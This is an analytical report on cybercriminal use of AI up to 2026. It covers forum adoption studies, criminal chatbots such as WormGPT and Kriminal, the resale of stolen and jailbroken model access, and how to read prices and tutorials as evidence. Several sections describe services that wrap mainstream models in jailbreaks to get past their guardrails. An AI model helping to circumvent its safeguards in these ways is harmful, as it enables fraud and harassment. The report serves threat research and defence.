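Forum members used AI more, but they did not obviously earn more from it. Some announced that they had finished a program with AI, then complained that nobody would buy it. Prices for software services fell, and in one typical thread about money, members mentioned supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual work. Hughes and colleagues conclude that AI help with coding had become normal without making people richer. Scammers took advantage of the demand by selling fake access to Claude.

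Members also began to seek and advertise AI skills. Sophos noticed this from 1 January 2026, when people known for recruiting programmers and fraudsters started advertising for prompt engineers, who specialise in writing instructions for AI models. Sellers labelled established attack software "AI-enabled" when it had gained little more than a connection to a language model. Sophos did not test the sellers' claims.

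In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model could find and combine software flaws about as well as highly skilled researchers. Some established forum members did not believe the news, while many speculated about what they could do with AI. In 2023 Sophos had found that professional criminals saw AI as a technology for the future, and the announcement gave them a specific capability to wait for.

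### Two scenarios, and where AI took hold

Hughes and colleagues compare their findings with two imagined futures at opposite extremes. They call the high extreme the Stand-Alone Complex, after the anime series *Ghost in the Shell*. In it, AI agents do most of the work of a criminal business, and one person can buy and run the whole package as a "crime-gang-in-a-box". Such packages would compete fiercely for the same hijacked computers, servers and customers. The work left for people would mostly be low-skilled maintenance.

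The low extreme is "vibercrime", a name taken from "vibe coding", in which criminals adopt AI piecemeal and the main business models stay the same. Skilled programmers become somewhat more productive and can manage more projects at once. Beginners enter the market with badly made products that they do not understand.

By July 2026 Hughes and colleagues saw elements of both the vibercrime and Stand-Alone Complex scenarios, in more mundane forms. Coding assistants were spreading much as the vibercrime scenario suggests, except that they had done little to help beginners. The closest match to the Stand-Alone Complex was among people who run large networks of fake accounts and websites. They were already automating their work before ChatGPT, and each account or page earned so little that they needed many to make a profit.

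Forum members who produce search spam publish large numbers of web pages to earn money from advertising. From 2024 their income per page fell as people asked chatbots instead of searching, or read Google's AI summaries without clicking on a link. Many responded by using AI to produce even more pages, though they still had to edit them by hand to stop Google marking them down. Some were also trying to get chatbots to recommend their companies by planting favourable material on sites the chatbots draw on, such as Reddit.

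People who run social media bots use AI to vary what the bots write and when they act. Platforms catch bots partly by looking for repetition, so variation helps the bots avoid detection. Hughes and colleagues consider this kind of disguise one of the clearer successes of AI in their data.

Romance fraudsters used AI to hold more conversations at once, to make a few conversations more convincing and to get fake accounts past identity checks. One claimed to clone a voice in real time and, in rare cases, to use a false face on video calls. Some complained that AI also hurt their business, because lonely people were turning to chatbots for romance and other people had become suspicious of anything that looked automatic. A few advised going back to human conversation and charging more for it.

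Hughes and colleagues worry more about harassment than hacking. By 2023, sellers were offering fake nude images of real women. Hughes and colleagues argue that people paid for these images because guardrails stopped them from making their own, and that a mainstream model without such guardrails does much more harm. Their example is Grok, which users used to make such images on a large scale in early 2026.

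There was far less evidence of AI use in technical crime. No forum member gave a credible account of using a language model to find new software flaws or meaningfully improve malware. Before 2026, members hardly discussed using agents to run servers, manage botnets or launder money. Agents did appear in 2026, mainly for dull administration and for running bots.

A study of a different forum had similar results. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a forum on the Tor network, for AI terms and found them in 1,102 of 373,024 posts and comments (0.30%). The hacking community accounted for 62% of the matches. The communities for attacking banks and laundering money are small, but they had only three and five matches, compared with about 19 and 33 expected at the average rate.

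Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" the communities where members exchange knowledge, although even in the hacking community it appears in only 1.04% of posts and comments. Their search terms were mainly product names and technical phrases and did not include "AI" on its own, so the search probably missed some discussion. The difference between communities is more reliable than the percentages. Members discuss AI in the communities where they learn and compare tools, but hardly at all in those where they move money.

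Hughes and colleagues advise governments, companies and police not to panic. They argue that most cybercrime depends little on programming skill, so a tool that speeds up programming changes little. They want AI companies to keep strengthening guardrails and governments to regulate platforms that tolerate harassment. They also expect new criminal markets to appear if legitimate businesses succeed in automating whole jobs. Their advice is about ordinary members of open forums up to July 2026, before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn, and they say little about skilled groups elsewhere.

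### Which criminals the studies miss

Despite differences in sampling, the studies agree that forum members mostly wanted mainstream models, that criminal chatbots disappointed them, and that AI helped more with repetitive work and deception than with hacking. Each study leaves out groups that may have behaved differently.

| Study | Whom it covers | Whom it largely misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Members of open forums, to July 2026 | Invitation-only forums, private groups, organised crime and states |
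| Dupont and colleagues | Members of 21 open and vetted forums, January–July 2025 | Makers of sexual images, private groups, anyone who took up AI later |
| Sophos reviews | Members of selected forums, 2023–2026 | People who experiment without posting |
| Sundriyal and colleagues | Members of English-language fraud communities on Dread, to January 2026 | Criminals who work in other languages or on other platforms |

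Studies of forums largely miss the Chinese-language gangs that run "sha zhu pan" fraud, in which scammers build up an online relationship before luring the victim into a fake investment. These gangs probably use AI a great deal, and Sophos noted in early 2025 that they frequently used AI text and images. They are organized more like an office than a forum, and have little need to ask strangers for advice. Hughes and colleagues likewise say their data offer little direct insight into the use of AI in fraud against companies, which they think more professional operations carry out.

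### Does silence mean failure?

Hughes and colleagues found no serious AI-based hacking tools for sale and no community of people improving prompts for malicious software. They infer that AI had not yet brought large gains to technical crime. This is an argument from silence, and much of their advice not to panic rests on it. It needs four premises:

1. Some offenders who gained a lot from AI would sell or teach their methods, or at least boast about them.
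2. Some of that activity would reach forums that researchers can read.
3. Researchers would notice it there.
4. It has had enough time to appear.

The history of the underground supports the first premise, since people have long sold tools to others and then sold help with using them. Hughes and colleagues add that AI is so fashionable that it would help to sell almost anything, and that a member with a repeatable method could win a lot of respect. For comparison, they point to spam, bots and romance fraud, where AI did help. Members discussed it and shared methods, and the researchers noticed.

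The comparison is imperfect because secrecy matters more in some crimes than in others. Someone who sells a guide to making e-books with ChatGPT loses little by publicising the idea, while a new way into company networks may stop working once defenders hear of it. Dupont and colleagues warn that participants may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves, and Sophos makes a similar point about criminals who experiment quietly. Hughes and colleagues accept that effective users may have little reason to post, but think sales and status would tempt some of them. That is plausible for toolmakers, but much less so for a group that earns more by using a method than by selling it. Google has since reported an AI-developed zero-day.

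Criminals may also have moved to private channels. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that some communities may have gone to Discord, Telegram and YouTube, but argue that forums are still large, active markets and that a major change elsewhere would spread to them. The Montreal findings help address this concern, because members of the elite forums were also sceptical, at least until July 2025.

*TeleHunt* (2026) found 3,471 cybercriminal communities on Telegram, most of which were public or had only light entry checks. But it found them largely by following links, which favours communities that want visitors. Its searches rarely led back to communities it had already found, which suggests that many more remained undiscovered. A trade in AI methods could exist on Telegram without appearing in the Cambridge archive.

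The hardest objection to answer is that criminals may be able to use mainstream AI tools without a criminal market around them. People used to sell help because criminal tools were awkward to use. A commercial coding assistant comes with instructions and can answer questions about how to use it, so its users have less reason to buy a guide. Hughes and colleagues themselves report that when members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces like a human, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents, and no local market developed.

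The absence of special tools is therefore weak evidence about the use of ordinary ones. If criminals were gaining from mainstream AI, we would expect them to trade in accounts, jailbreaks and the services of people who know how to use it, and all of these were on sale by 2026. Hughes and colleagues do not deny that members were using AI more, but they argue that it was not making them noticeably richer. The complaints about unsold software support this view, but they come from people who tried to sell programs, not from people who used them to commit crimes.

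A fall in discussion can also mean either success or failure. Talk of using AI to write web articles peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues interpret as a sign of success, because members no longer needed to ask once the methods worked. Talk of criminal AI services also rose and fell, which they interpret as failure. The graphs alone could not distinguish the two cases, but the posts make both interpretations reasonable. Members described article-writing methods that worked, whereas they mostly asked for access to criminal chatbots or complained about them.

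The fourth premise is much stronger for chatbots than for agents. By July 2026, criminals had spent more than three years with the chance to develop uses for ChatGPT, but the mass adoption of Claude for coding had begun only about six months earlier. Hughes and colleagues themselves say that criminal innovations take a long time to mature.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the objections matter. Suppose a watcher starts with a 30% estimate that many offenders are making large gains through specialised criminal AI tools. If they are, suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody trades in the tools, a 90% chance that the trade reaches forums that researchers can read, and a 95% chance that researchers notice it. Multiplying these gives a 77% chance of seeing the trade and a 23% chance of silence. If AI brings no large gains, suppose there is a 95% chance of silence and a 5%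 chance that researchers mistake hype for a real trade.

The likelihood ratio of silence is 23% divided by 95%, or 0.24, which counts against the hypothesis because it is below 1. The odds fall from 30:70 to about 7:70, a 9% chance. The table repeats the calculation for two other possibilities, comparing each with the possibility of no large gains.

| Possibility (invented figures) | Somebody trades | Trade reaches readable forums | Researchers notice | Chance of silence | Likelihood ratio | A 30% chance becomes |
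|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many offenders gain from special criminal tools | 90% | 90% | 95% | 23% | 0.24 | 9% |
| Many offenders gain from mainstream tools | 40% | 90% | 95% | 66% | 0.69 | 23% |
| A few skilled groups gain and keep quiet | 20% | 40% | 95% | 92% | 0.97 | 29% |

Given these numbers, silence is good evidence against a boom in special criminal tools, weak evidence against gains from mainstream tools, and almost no evidence about a few secretive groups. Agreement between studies adds less than it seems to, because Sophos and the Montreal team both read Exploit, XSS and BreachForums, and every study misses criminals who keep quiet. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the ratio of 0.24 three times, once for each research team, which would cut the probability of a boom from 30% to below 1%.

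## What do criminal AI products and their prices reveal?

The market for criminal AI products sometimes provides better evidence than forum talk, because buyers have to spend money. The number of advertisements and the asking price are the easiest figures to collect, but they carry little information. Researchers who have analyzed criminal AI products have mostly found that they run on ordinary commercial or open-weight models, so a new product rarely means that criminals have a new capability.

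### What is on sale

Sellers offer much more than the best-known product, a chatbot without guardrails. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) groups the advertisements on English- and Russian-language forums by purpose: fake images, malicious software, phishing, research, help with code, and attacks on software flaws. Sellers of almost every notable tool said it helped with phishing. They also copied the pricing of legitimate software, with advertising in many free versions and higher prices for extras such as image generation.

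Fake images and video can help fraudsters pass the identity checks that banks and other companies run on new customers. Voice systems do the work of a call centre. In May 2025, Dupont and colleagues found a seller on Exploit offering software that would phone victims in several languages, hold a conversation, and ask for a passcode or transfer the call to a human fraudster. The seller promised to adapt it to each customer's scheme.

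AI also helps sellers sort stolen data. In November, *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (Markovic, 2026) described a shop that the security company Hudson Rock had discovered. The shop sells data from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and browser records. For each infected computer, it provides an AI-written description of who seems to own it, where that person works and which accounts might be valuable. The data from one computer, probably at the front desk of a Canadian eye clinic, cost $10.

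Criminals could already search such shops by location and type of account. The descriptions save them from reading the files, which fits the wider pattern of criminals using AI for dull work. Hudson Rock matched several of the files to its own records, and some came from infections less than 24 hours old, so at least part of the stock was real. Hudson Rock had not verified the operator's claim to hold tens of millions of files, or confirmed that anybody had bought a file.

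### WormGPT, FraudGPT and what was inside them

In July 2023 WormGPT cost €109 a month, and FraudGPT appeared at €90. Their sellers promised help with malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites.

When WormGPT's developers shut it down, they described it as no more than an unrestricted ChatGPT. Hughes and colleagues quote a very similar farewell from the supposed developers of an unnamed criminal chatbot, who added that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model. But a member of Dread said in 2025 that WormGPT passed customers' questions to the real ChatGPT with a jailbreak attached. On either account, the developers had not built their own model.

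A long list of criminal AI brands is weak evidence of a large trade. Dupont and colleagues read 50 forum threads about criminal AI products from the first half of 2025. The threads named 27 products, but 21 of them came up only once or twice. Some products looked unfinished, and others vanished within months because nobody was interested. Forum members also kept mentioning products that were gone, naming WormGPT in 13 of the threads and FraudGPT in nine.

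### The Malla study

The most thorough study of these products, *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground forums and markets between November 2022 and October 2023. They filtered these with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand, which left 25 listings for 14 paid services. They also found 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where anyone can publish a chatbot. The study's headline figure of 212 malicious services includes both groups, so 93% of the services were free.

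The team identified eight underlying models by reading source code, web pages and network traffic, and by training a classifier to recognise each model's style. Four came from OpenAI, two came from Anthropic, and two were modified versions of Meta's Llama. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the 198 free chatbots.

With approval from their university's ethics board, Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the paid services, two of them as free samples. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access. DarkBERT's seller became suspicious of their questions and refused to sell.

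They gave each of the nine services 31 harmful requests from sellers' own advertisements, three times each. For requests that asked for code, they checked whether the code compiled, meaning that a computer could turn it into a program. This is a weak test, because a program can compile and still do nothing useful. The table compares the results with the price, the reviews and whether the service still worked in March 2024.

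| Service | Price in 2023 | Code answers that compiled | Steady good reviews | Working in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | Not reported | No |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | 65% | Yes | No |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 57% | Yes | No |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | Yes | No |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | 29% | Not reported | Yes |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% | Not reported | No |
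| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | 21% | Yes | Yes |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | 11% | Not reported | Yes |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | Not reported | Yes |

The services did worse on harder tests. Lin and colleagues asked them for programs to attack two known flaws in a piece of call-centre software. Of the 50 programs they produced, 22 compiled and none worked. In a separate test, 83 people recruited online judged a mixture of genuine and phishing emails. They recognised 78% of the phishing emails from the criminal services, compared with 69% of older, human-written ones. The AI-written emails more often made urgent demands for personal information, which made readers suspicious.

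The team also looked for evidence that criminals had used this material. They found no match among 71 real phishing emails and 36,343 phishing pages, and none of the malicious code samples had appeared on VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malware. This was a weak test because a model rarely produces the same text twice and 71 emails is a small sample.

Lin and colleagues traced two cryptocurrency addresses belonging to WormGPT and counted 84 incoming payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They valued these at $28,325, which may be too high. The coins they list, 0.24 bitcoin and 2.4 ether, were worth only about $10,000 to $12,000 at the exchange rates of those weeks, and 84 payments at WormGPT's monthly price would also come to about $10,000. Some of the people who paid got nothing for their money, and payments continued for weeks after the developers announced WormGPT's closure.

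### What had changed by 2026

AI models are much better than they were in 2023, so the failed attacks of that year don't show what a criminal service can do now. But these services still rely on other people's models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) examined Xanthorox, which its sellers described as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI". It actually ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini, that its developers had connected to open-source software. Google shut down the accounts and projects behind it.

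In August 2026, Todd reported a similar case in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. Researchers at the security company ThreatDown found that Kriminal, a chatbot with "no filters, no guardrails", was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. Anyone could find the site through Google and choose from five subscription levels.

New criminal AI products kept appearing. In August, *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026) covered one. In September, Sophos' *Devil’s advocate?* described another, Luciferus, which *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) presented as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. In December, CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) reported that sellers were selling beginners ordinary models disguised as hacking software.

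Press coverage can make old products look new. *DIG AI* (Underhill, 2026), written in late October, covers an uncensored dark-web tool of the same name that researchers had already identified in 2025. Anyone who dated products by their news coverage would have counted the tool as new that autumn.

These services use models built by others, so the release of a stronger mainstream or open-weight model is an earlier sign of what they will be able to do than any advertisement for a criminal service. The advertisements are more useful for showing which tasks sellers expect customers to pay for. A service that runs on a commercial model also leaves traces in that company's platform records, as Xanthorox did.

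### Access reselling

Many buyers skip criminal-branded AI products and look for cheap access to a mainstream model. Threads about reselling OpenAI credit increased in the Cambridge archive within months of ChatGPT's release. In *AI-as-a-service*, Sandle (2026) described a criminal market turning away from building models and towards sharing tools, prompts and access.

Some sellers of access to AI models steal API keys, the codes that let software use a model and bill the account's owner. Google found attackers collecting these keys from poorly secured open-source AI tools. Other sellers use false identities to claim free trials and student offers, or share one paid account among many customers. Forum members who have lost their accounts also ask for help getting around bans, as they used to do with social media.

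In June 2025 a seller on Exploit offered accounts with a $250-a-month Google AI subscription for $80 each. This 68% discount is easier to interpret than the price of a criminal chatbot, because the genuine product's features and price are public. The discount partly reflects the risk that the account will stop working. A smaller discount could mean that stolen accounts had become scarcer, perhaps because Google had improved its fraud checks, or that demand had grown.

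Demand for AI accounts does not necessarily reflect demand for criminal help. Hughes and colleagues found many members looking for cheap accounts because they kept reaching their usage limits. Some customers live in countries that restrict AI services. A busy trade in Claude accounts would show that forum members value Claude, but not what they use it for.

Buyers can be scammed too. The fake offers of Claude access that spread in 2026 are indirect evidence of demand, since scammers have to offer something people want. They also mean that any count of advertisements includes some fake ones.

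### Which market facts carry information

The number of advertisements is the weakest indicator. One seller posted 11 of the 25 listings in the Malla study, and 24 of the 25 were still up in March 2024, when only four of the nine services the team had tested still worked. WormGPT's shop was still online in June 2024, ten months after the product had closed. Because listings often stay up after products stop working, a count of them tends to grow even when sales do not.

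Lin and colleagues found no clear link between asking price and quality. As the table shows, BadGPT at $120 a month did far worse than Evil-GPT at $10. Buyers usually can't test a product before paying, so a seller can charge a high price for something worthless, at least until other buyers hear about it.

In this small sample, survival was a poor sign of quality. Code from the four surviving services compiled 5% to 29% of the time, while code from four of the five that had disappeared compiled more than 50% of the time. The main reason is that three of the better services depended on old OpenAI models, which OpenAI withdrew in January 2024, so they may have disappeared even though their customers were happy. Continuing to work after a supplier strengthens its guardrails would be much better evidence of skill than survival alone.

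Reviews were a somewhat better guide to quality. Three of the four services that produced the most working code had consistently good reviews, compared with only one weak service. However, the listing pages contained no complaints of fraud. Buyers accused WormGPT, FraudGPT and two other services of fraud in separate threads that the sellers didn't control, so anyone who monitors only the listing pages will miss these complaints.

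Payments are stronger evidence than praise, but they show only that the advertising persuaded buyers, not that the product works. A seller can also fake payments by sending money to their own address for little more than the transaction fee. Escrow makes this more expensive if the operator takes a commission, and it discourages sellers who have nothing to deliver. In May 2025 a Dread member offered $120 an hour, through escrow, for help setting up AI models that would answer illegal questions, which is better evidence of demand than many requests for a free copy of WormGPT.

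Hudson Rock found a stolen-data shop where files start at $0.25, but customers must first deposit at least $100 in cryptocurrency. The minimum deposit might be a real shop's way to avoid handling tiny payments or a swindler's way to collect deposits.

Repeat purchases would be the best indicator of buyer satisfaction, and because most criminal chatbots charge by the month, the renewal rate would measure them directly. The 84 payments to WormGPT could have come from 84 people who each paid once or from a much smaller group who renewed, and only renewals would suggest satisfaction. Refunds are harder to interpret. A seller who gives them is probably more honest than one who doesn't, but many refunds mean many failures, so an analyst would also need to know the number of sales.

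### Can a price measure guardrails?

Hughes and colleagues suggest that if people buy fake nude images because guardrails stop them from making their own, tracking the price over time could show how well some guardrails work. They support this idea with a single advertisement from the second quarter of 2023, in which the seller charged $1 an image, with a small discount for larger orders.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Buyers have little reason to pay for something a free chatbot will do, but they need only one model that will do the job. Once Grok would make such images, other companies' guardrails could do little to keep the price up. At best, the price measures the weakest guardrails on any model that is good enough, and a capable open-weight model could push that price close to the cost of running a computer.

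A falling price is also ambiguous. Suppose a service that gets a commercial model past its guardrails cost $100 a month in January and $50 in July. The guardrails may have weakened, so that sellers spend less time finding jailbreaks and some customers no longer need a seller. More sellers may have entered the market and undercut one another. Or customers may have lost interest. Any of these changes would lower the price, so the fall alone does not favour one explanation over the others, though other data could.

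| Invented figures | January | July, if guardrails weakened | July, if more sellers entered | July, if demand fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per month | $100 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Days a typical jailbreak keeps working | 5 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Independent sellers | 10 | 25 | 25 | 6 |
| Completed sales per month | 200 | 100 to 300 | 350 | 80 |

Counting sellers is the easiest check, but weaker guardrails also make it easier to become a seller, so the count can't show whether guardrails have weakened or competition has simply increased. Testing how long jailbreaks last distinguishes these two explanations. Sales figures then show whether the market is crowded or shrinking.

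Suppose a watcher starts by thinking that the three explanations (weaker guardrails, more sellers and lower demand) are equally likely. Tests then show that jailbreaks stop working as quickly as before. This result has a 10% chance if guardrails have weakened and a 90% chance otherwise, so the probability of weaker guardrails drops from 33% to 5%. The watcher then learns that sales have risen. If the chance of this is 50% with weaker guardrails, 80% with more sellers and 10% with lower demand, the probabilities become 6%, 84% and 10%. The guardrails are probably as strong as they were, but more people are paying to get around them.

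Prices seem to have fallen. In 2023, eight of the 14 services in the Malla study charged monthly fees of about $65 to $199, with a median of roughly $95. In December 2026, CNews put ordinary subscriptions at $20 to $50. *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия* (Antipov, 2026) reported one at $8 in August 2026. The gap is large, although these figures come from different samples and do not form a proper price series.

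Weaker guardrails on the leading models probably did not cause the fall in prices, since forum members have complained since late 2024 that jailbreaks are harder to find. Competition may have increased. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported in June that Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon saw a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web. Demand may also have fallen, because discussion of criminal chatbots in the Cambridge archive has declined since early 2024. Better open-weight models may also have made the services cheaper to run. Without sales figures, it is unclear whether the market is growing or shrinking.

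Comparing the price of ordinary resold access to a model with the price of jailbroken access to the same model would remove some of the ambiguity. If stolen accounts become plentiful or criminals lose interest in the model, both prices should fall. The gap between them should shrink mainly when jailbreaking becomes easier or more sellers learn how to do it, and tests of how long jailbreaks last could separate those two causes. Kriminal's subscriptions and ordinary resold Grok accounts would be a suitable pair to compare if someone first confirmed that Kriminal answers what Grok refuses.

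## What do criminal tutorials show that advertisements do not?

Unlike an advertisement, a useful tutorial has to name the tools, put the steps in order and warn readers about what goes wrong. Outsiders can then see which parts of the crime are easy, which are hard and which companies could stop it.

The subjects of tutorials are also informative, because a step that many people teach is probably the bottleneck. F-Secure notes that stealing payment-card details can be fairly easy, but using them is much harder because companies quickly flag or block the transactions. Card criminals therefore write tutorials about getting past those checks.

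Criminals who teach their methods also reveal them to defenders, who can read the lessons. In Help Net Security's *Assessing the habits and tactics of organized credit card fraud gangs*, Rick Holland of the security company Digital Shadows said that fraud courses bring in more criminals but also let card companies learn the methods and adjust. LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2026), which sells fraud controls, used fraudsters' complaints to identify the controls that obstruct them most, such as checks that a live person is in front of the camera.

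### From tutorial to crime script

Crime script analysis breaks an offence into steps and identifies what the offender needs at each one. In 1994, the criminologist Derek Cornish proposed a standard version with nine steps, or "scenes". Hutchings and Pastrana (2019), in *Understanding eWhoring*, applied it to a fraud in which offenders pose as the person in stolen sexual images and charge customers for pictures or video chats. They searched HackForums for thread titles containing words such as "guide" and used software to remove threads in which users were only requesting a guide. This left 297 threads with 6,519 posts, which one researcher sorted into Cornish's scenes.

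| Cornish's scene | What the offender does | Difficulty that members described |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Learns the method | False and copied tutorials |
| Entry | Obtains images | Websites recognise overused images |
| Pre-condition | Invents an identity and opens accounts | Checks on phone numbers and bank details |
| Instrumental pre-condition | Finds customers | Platforms remove advertisements and accounts |
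| Instrumental initiation | Negotiates | Customers want proof or free samples |
| Instrumental actualization | Takes payment | Customers reverse payments |
| Doing | Delivers the images or video | Faked video looks unnatural |
| Post-condition | Ends contact or keeps selling | Some fear of exposure |
| Exit | Turns the payment into usable money | Frozen accounts and poor exchange rates |

An advertisement for a set of images would have given the price, usually about $20, but none of the difficulties described in the tutorials. Hutchings and Pastrana used those difficulties to suggest a countermeasure for every stage of the crime. For example, websites could share digital fingerprints of known images and block any copies. PayPal had already closed many accounts, which pushed some offenders towards gift cards.

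In *Discovering credit card fraud methods in online tutorials* (2016), van Hardeveld, Webber and O'Hara did the same for "carding", the business of turning stolen card details into money. They found that police would have few chances to catch someone who followed the usual script meticulously. But offenders often strayed from it, which made it harder to design prevention measures around it. A tutorial describes how its author thinks the crime should go, so anyone who treats it as a record of real crimes will overestimate how well criminals carry them out. In *Deviating from the cybercriminal script*, van Hardeveld went on to study the mistakes and biases that tutorials leave out.

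### Which steps did AI take over?

A crime script can also show how much of a scheme AI has automated. Hughes and colleagues quote a forum tutorial from the third quarter of 2024 on making e-books with ChatGPT, a common and fairly harmless way for members to try to make easy money. The table shows how the work is divided.

| Step | What ChatGPT does | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a subject | Suggests popular categories | Picks one |
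| Plan the book | Writes an outline | Copies it into a document |
| Write the chapters | Produces the text | Asks for each chapter and pastes it in |
| Finish the book | Nothing mentioned | Corrects mistakes, makes the prose sound human, adds graphics |
| Sell the book | Nothing mentioned | Finds buyers and takes payment |

The quoted instructions end with a finished book and do not cover finding buyers, which was one of the main difficulties in eWhoring. Hughes and colleagues found that schemes like this often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week, even when run on a large scale.

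The remaining human work limits the gain. Suppose writing a book takes 40 hours and everything else takes 10. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls from 50 hours to 11. The writing is 40 times faster, but one person can make only about four and a half times as many books and may not find more buyers.

Tutorials for the same scheme are therefore worth comparing over time. A new e-book tutorial in which an AI agent also edited and sold the books would be more significant than a hundred new copies of the 2024 version.

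### Free tutorials often come late

People who find a profitable method tend to keep it secret at first. Hutchings and Pastrana quote a member who warned that sharing a new method could cost hundreds of dollars in exchange for a few reputation points. Once rivals have found the method or defences have improved, its owner may earn more from selling lessons than from using it. Hughes and colleagues observed that members sell ready-made scripts and methods, or give them away once they have become much less effective. Methods eventually become obsolete, although the tutorials may stay online. Some eWhoring tutorials recommended AOL Instant Messenger and MSN Messenger, which no longer exist.

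A free tutorial may therefore appear when a method is no longer profitable. Forum members know this. In a late 2023 discussion about making money from AI-generated influencers, one pointed out that YouTubers were already covering the idea, so only beginners would find it new. Another said that the few who succeed avoid attention, while some who fail become "gurus" and pretend to be successful.

The pattern has exceptions, because some teachers gain from having more pupils. Members gave away eWhoring tutorials while the fraud still paid, and Hutchings and Pastrana suspect that this helped create demand for image sets. Harm also doesn't necessarily fall with profits, because offenders who make less from each victim may approach more victims to earn the same amount. In late 2018, about 100 HackForums members a month were posting on the eWhoring board for the first time, although the fraud was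 at least eight years old. The cycle also depends on people wanting to make money, so it may not apply to harassment, or to guides in child-abuse and extremist communities.

The first paid lessons from an established member are probably more useful for early warning than free copies. Free copies are better evidence that many beginners are about to try the method.

### Can less talk mean more use?

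Hughes and colleagues interpret the decline in threads about AI-written web articles as a sign of success. They could be right, because people ask most of their questions while they are learning. The number of posts therefore depends on how many people are starting, while the amount of use depends on everyone still using the method. Suppose 100 people start in the first month, 90 in the second and so on down to 10 in the tenth, and each posts one question on starting. Monthly posts fall by 90%, but if nobody gives up, the number of users rises from 100 to 550.

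But the same posts are also consistent with a decline in users. If a fifth of existing users quit each month, the number of users peaks at about 254 in the fifth month and falls to about 170 by the tenth. The post count is identical in both cases, so it cannot show whether use is still growing.

Falling advertising income from web pages could also explain the decline in threads, as could the loss of forum members that some users complained about. As AI became an ordinary part of web publishing, the topic model may also have started grouping some of these threads with general publishing threads.

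Some posts suggest successful adoption. In 2024 one member described writing a paragraph, having ChatGPT expand it in the same style, and so far avoiding any penalty from Google. Another explained how to turn a directory of local doctors into hundreds of pages. These accounts show that the method worked for some people, but not that more people were using it. A monthly count of machine-written pages on the web would be better evidence. If forum members went from asking whether a method works to asking how to keep it working, that would also suggest real use.

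### Most tutorials are bad

Terbium Labs, a company that monitored the dark web, bought and analysed fraud guides before generative AI became widespread. Terbium Labs (2017) judged 74% of more than 1,000 guides useless and up to 20% capable of causing financial harm. In 2019 it studied nearly 30,000 guides, 75% of which were repackaged duplicates, according to WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities. Counting each guide as a separate method would have overestimated the number of methods at least fourfold.

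Many of the guides were also old. Axios' *Hacking guides are cheap, plentiful and out of date* (2019) reported that only 5% of the 44,000 documents Terbium Labs bought dated from 2018 or later. One seller padded a collection with *Cabinetry for Dummies*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Dark Web Fraudsters Defraud Each Other with Fraud Guides*, 11% of Terbium's attempted purchases were scams. Terbium Labs (2019) still considered the guides useful for learning which methods were popular and which data fraudsters wanted most.

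Some people write tutorials to improve their standing. Hutchings and Pastrana found members copying other people's work, apparently to earn reputation points, and AI has made this easier. Hughes and colleagues describe members posting long, bulleted, obviously chatbot-written explanations of basic security ideas. The e-book tutorial suggests cryptocurrency and online retail as subjects, so some of the resulting books probably gave more bad advice about making money.

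### How to recognise a tutorial that works

Fluent writing was never strong evidence that an author knew the subject, and chatbots can now produce it for free. The replies to a tutorial are usually more useful than the tutorial itself. The best sign that a method works is a report from someone else who has reproduced it and gives details the author did not, such as what it cost or which part failed.

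Specific questions are also good evidence that readers are trying a method, since someone who asks about the sixth step has probably completed the first five. Complaints can show this too. eWhoring tutorials on faking live video often drew many replies from people who were stuck, which showed that readers were trying the method but many still found it too hard.

Corrections and updates to a tutorial show that somebody is still using the method. They matter more for AI than for most subjects because example prompts quickly go out of date as companies update their models, as Hughes and colleagues note. If an author revises a tutorial after each new model, people are probably still using it. A tutorial built around a 2024 prompt, with no later replies, is probably no longer in use.

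Praise from subscribers is much weaker evidence. *DarkGram* (Saha Roy, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2024) studied 339 criminal Telegram channels, each with at least 10,000 followers, and found that 28.1% of the links shared there led to phishing and 38% of the shared programs contained malicious software. Most of the emoji reactions to these posts were still positive, presumably because subscribers had not noticed the danger.

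Supposed proof does not make an advertisement much more reliable. Saha Roy and colleagues checked 1,000 posts that mentioned "proof" in channels offering stolen accounts, and 849 had screenshots or videos of apparent success. Such images are easy to fake, and some eWhoring tutorials taught readers to alter payment receipts.

Watchers can also check less on Telegram than on a forum. Of the 339 channels, 172 did not allow replies, so nobody could ask a question or correct a mistake. In *Uncovering the Trust Signals Supporting Telegram’s Cybercrime Economy*, Ricaldi, Marjanov and colleagues examined more than 1.1 million messages from 167 communities and found fewer signs of trustworthiness, such as customers vouching for a seller, than on forums. They could not verify the signs they did find.

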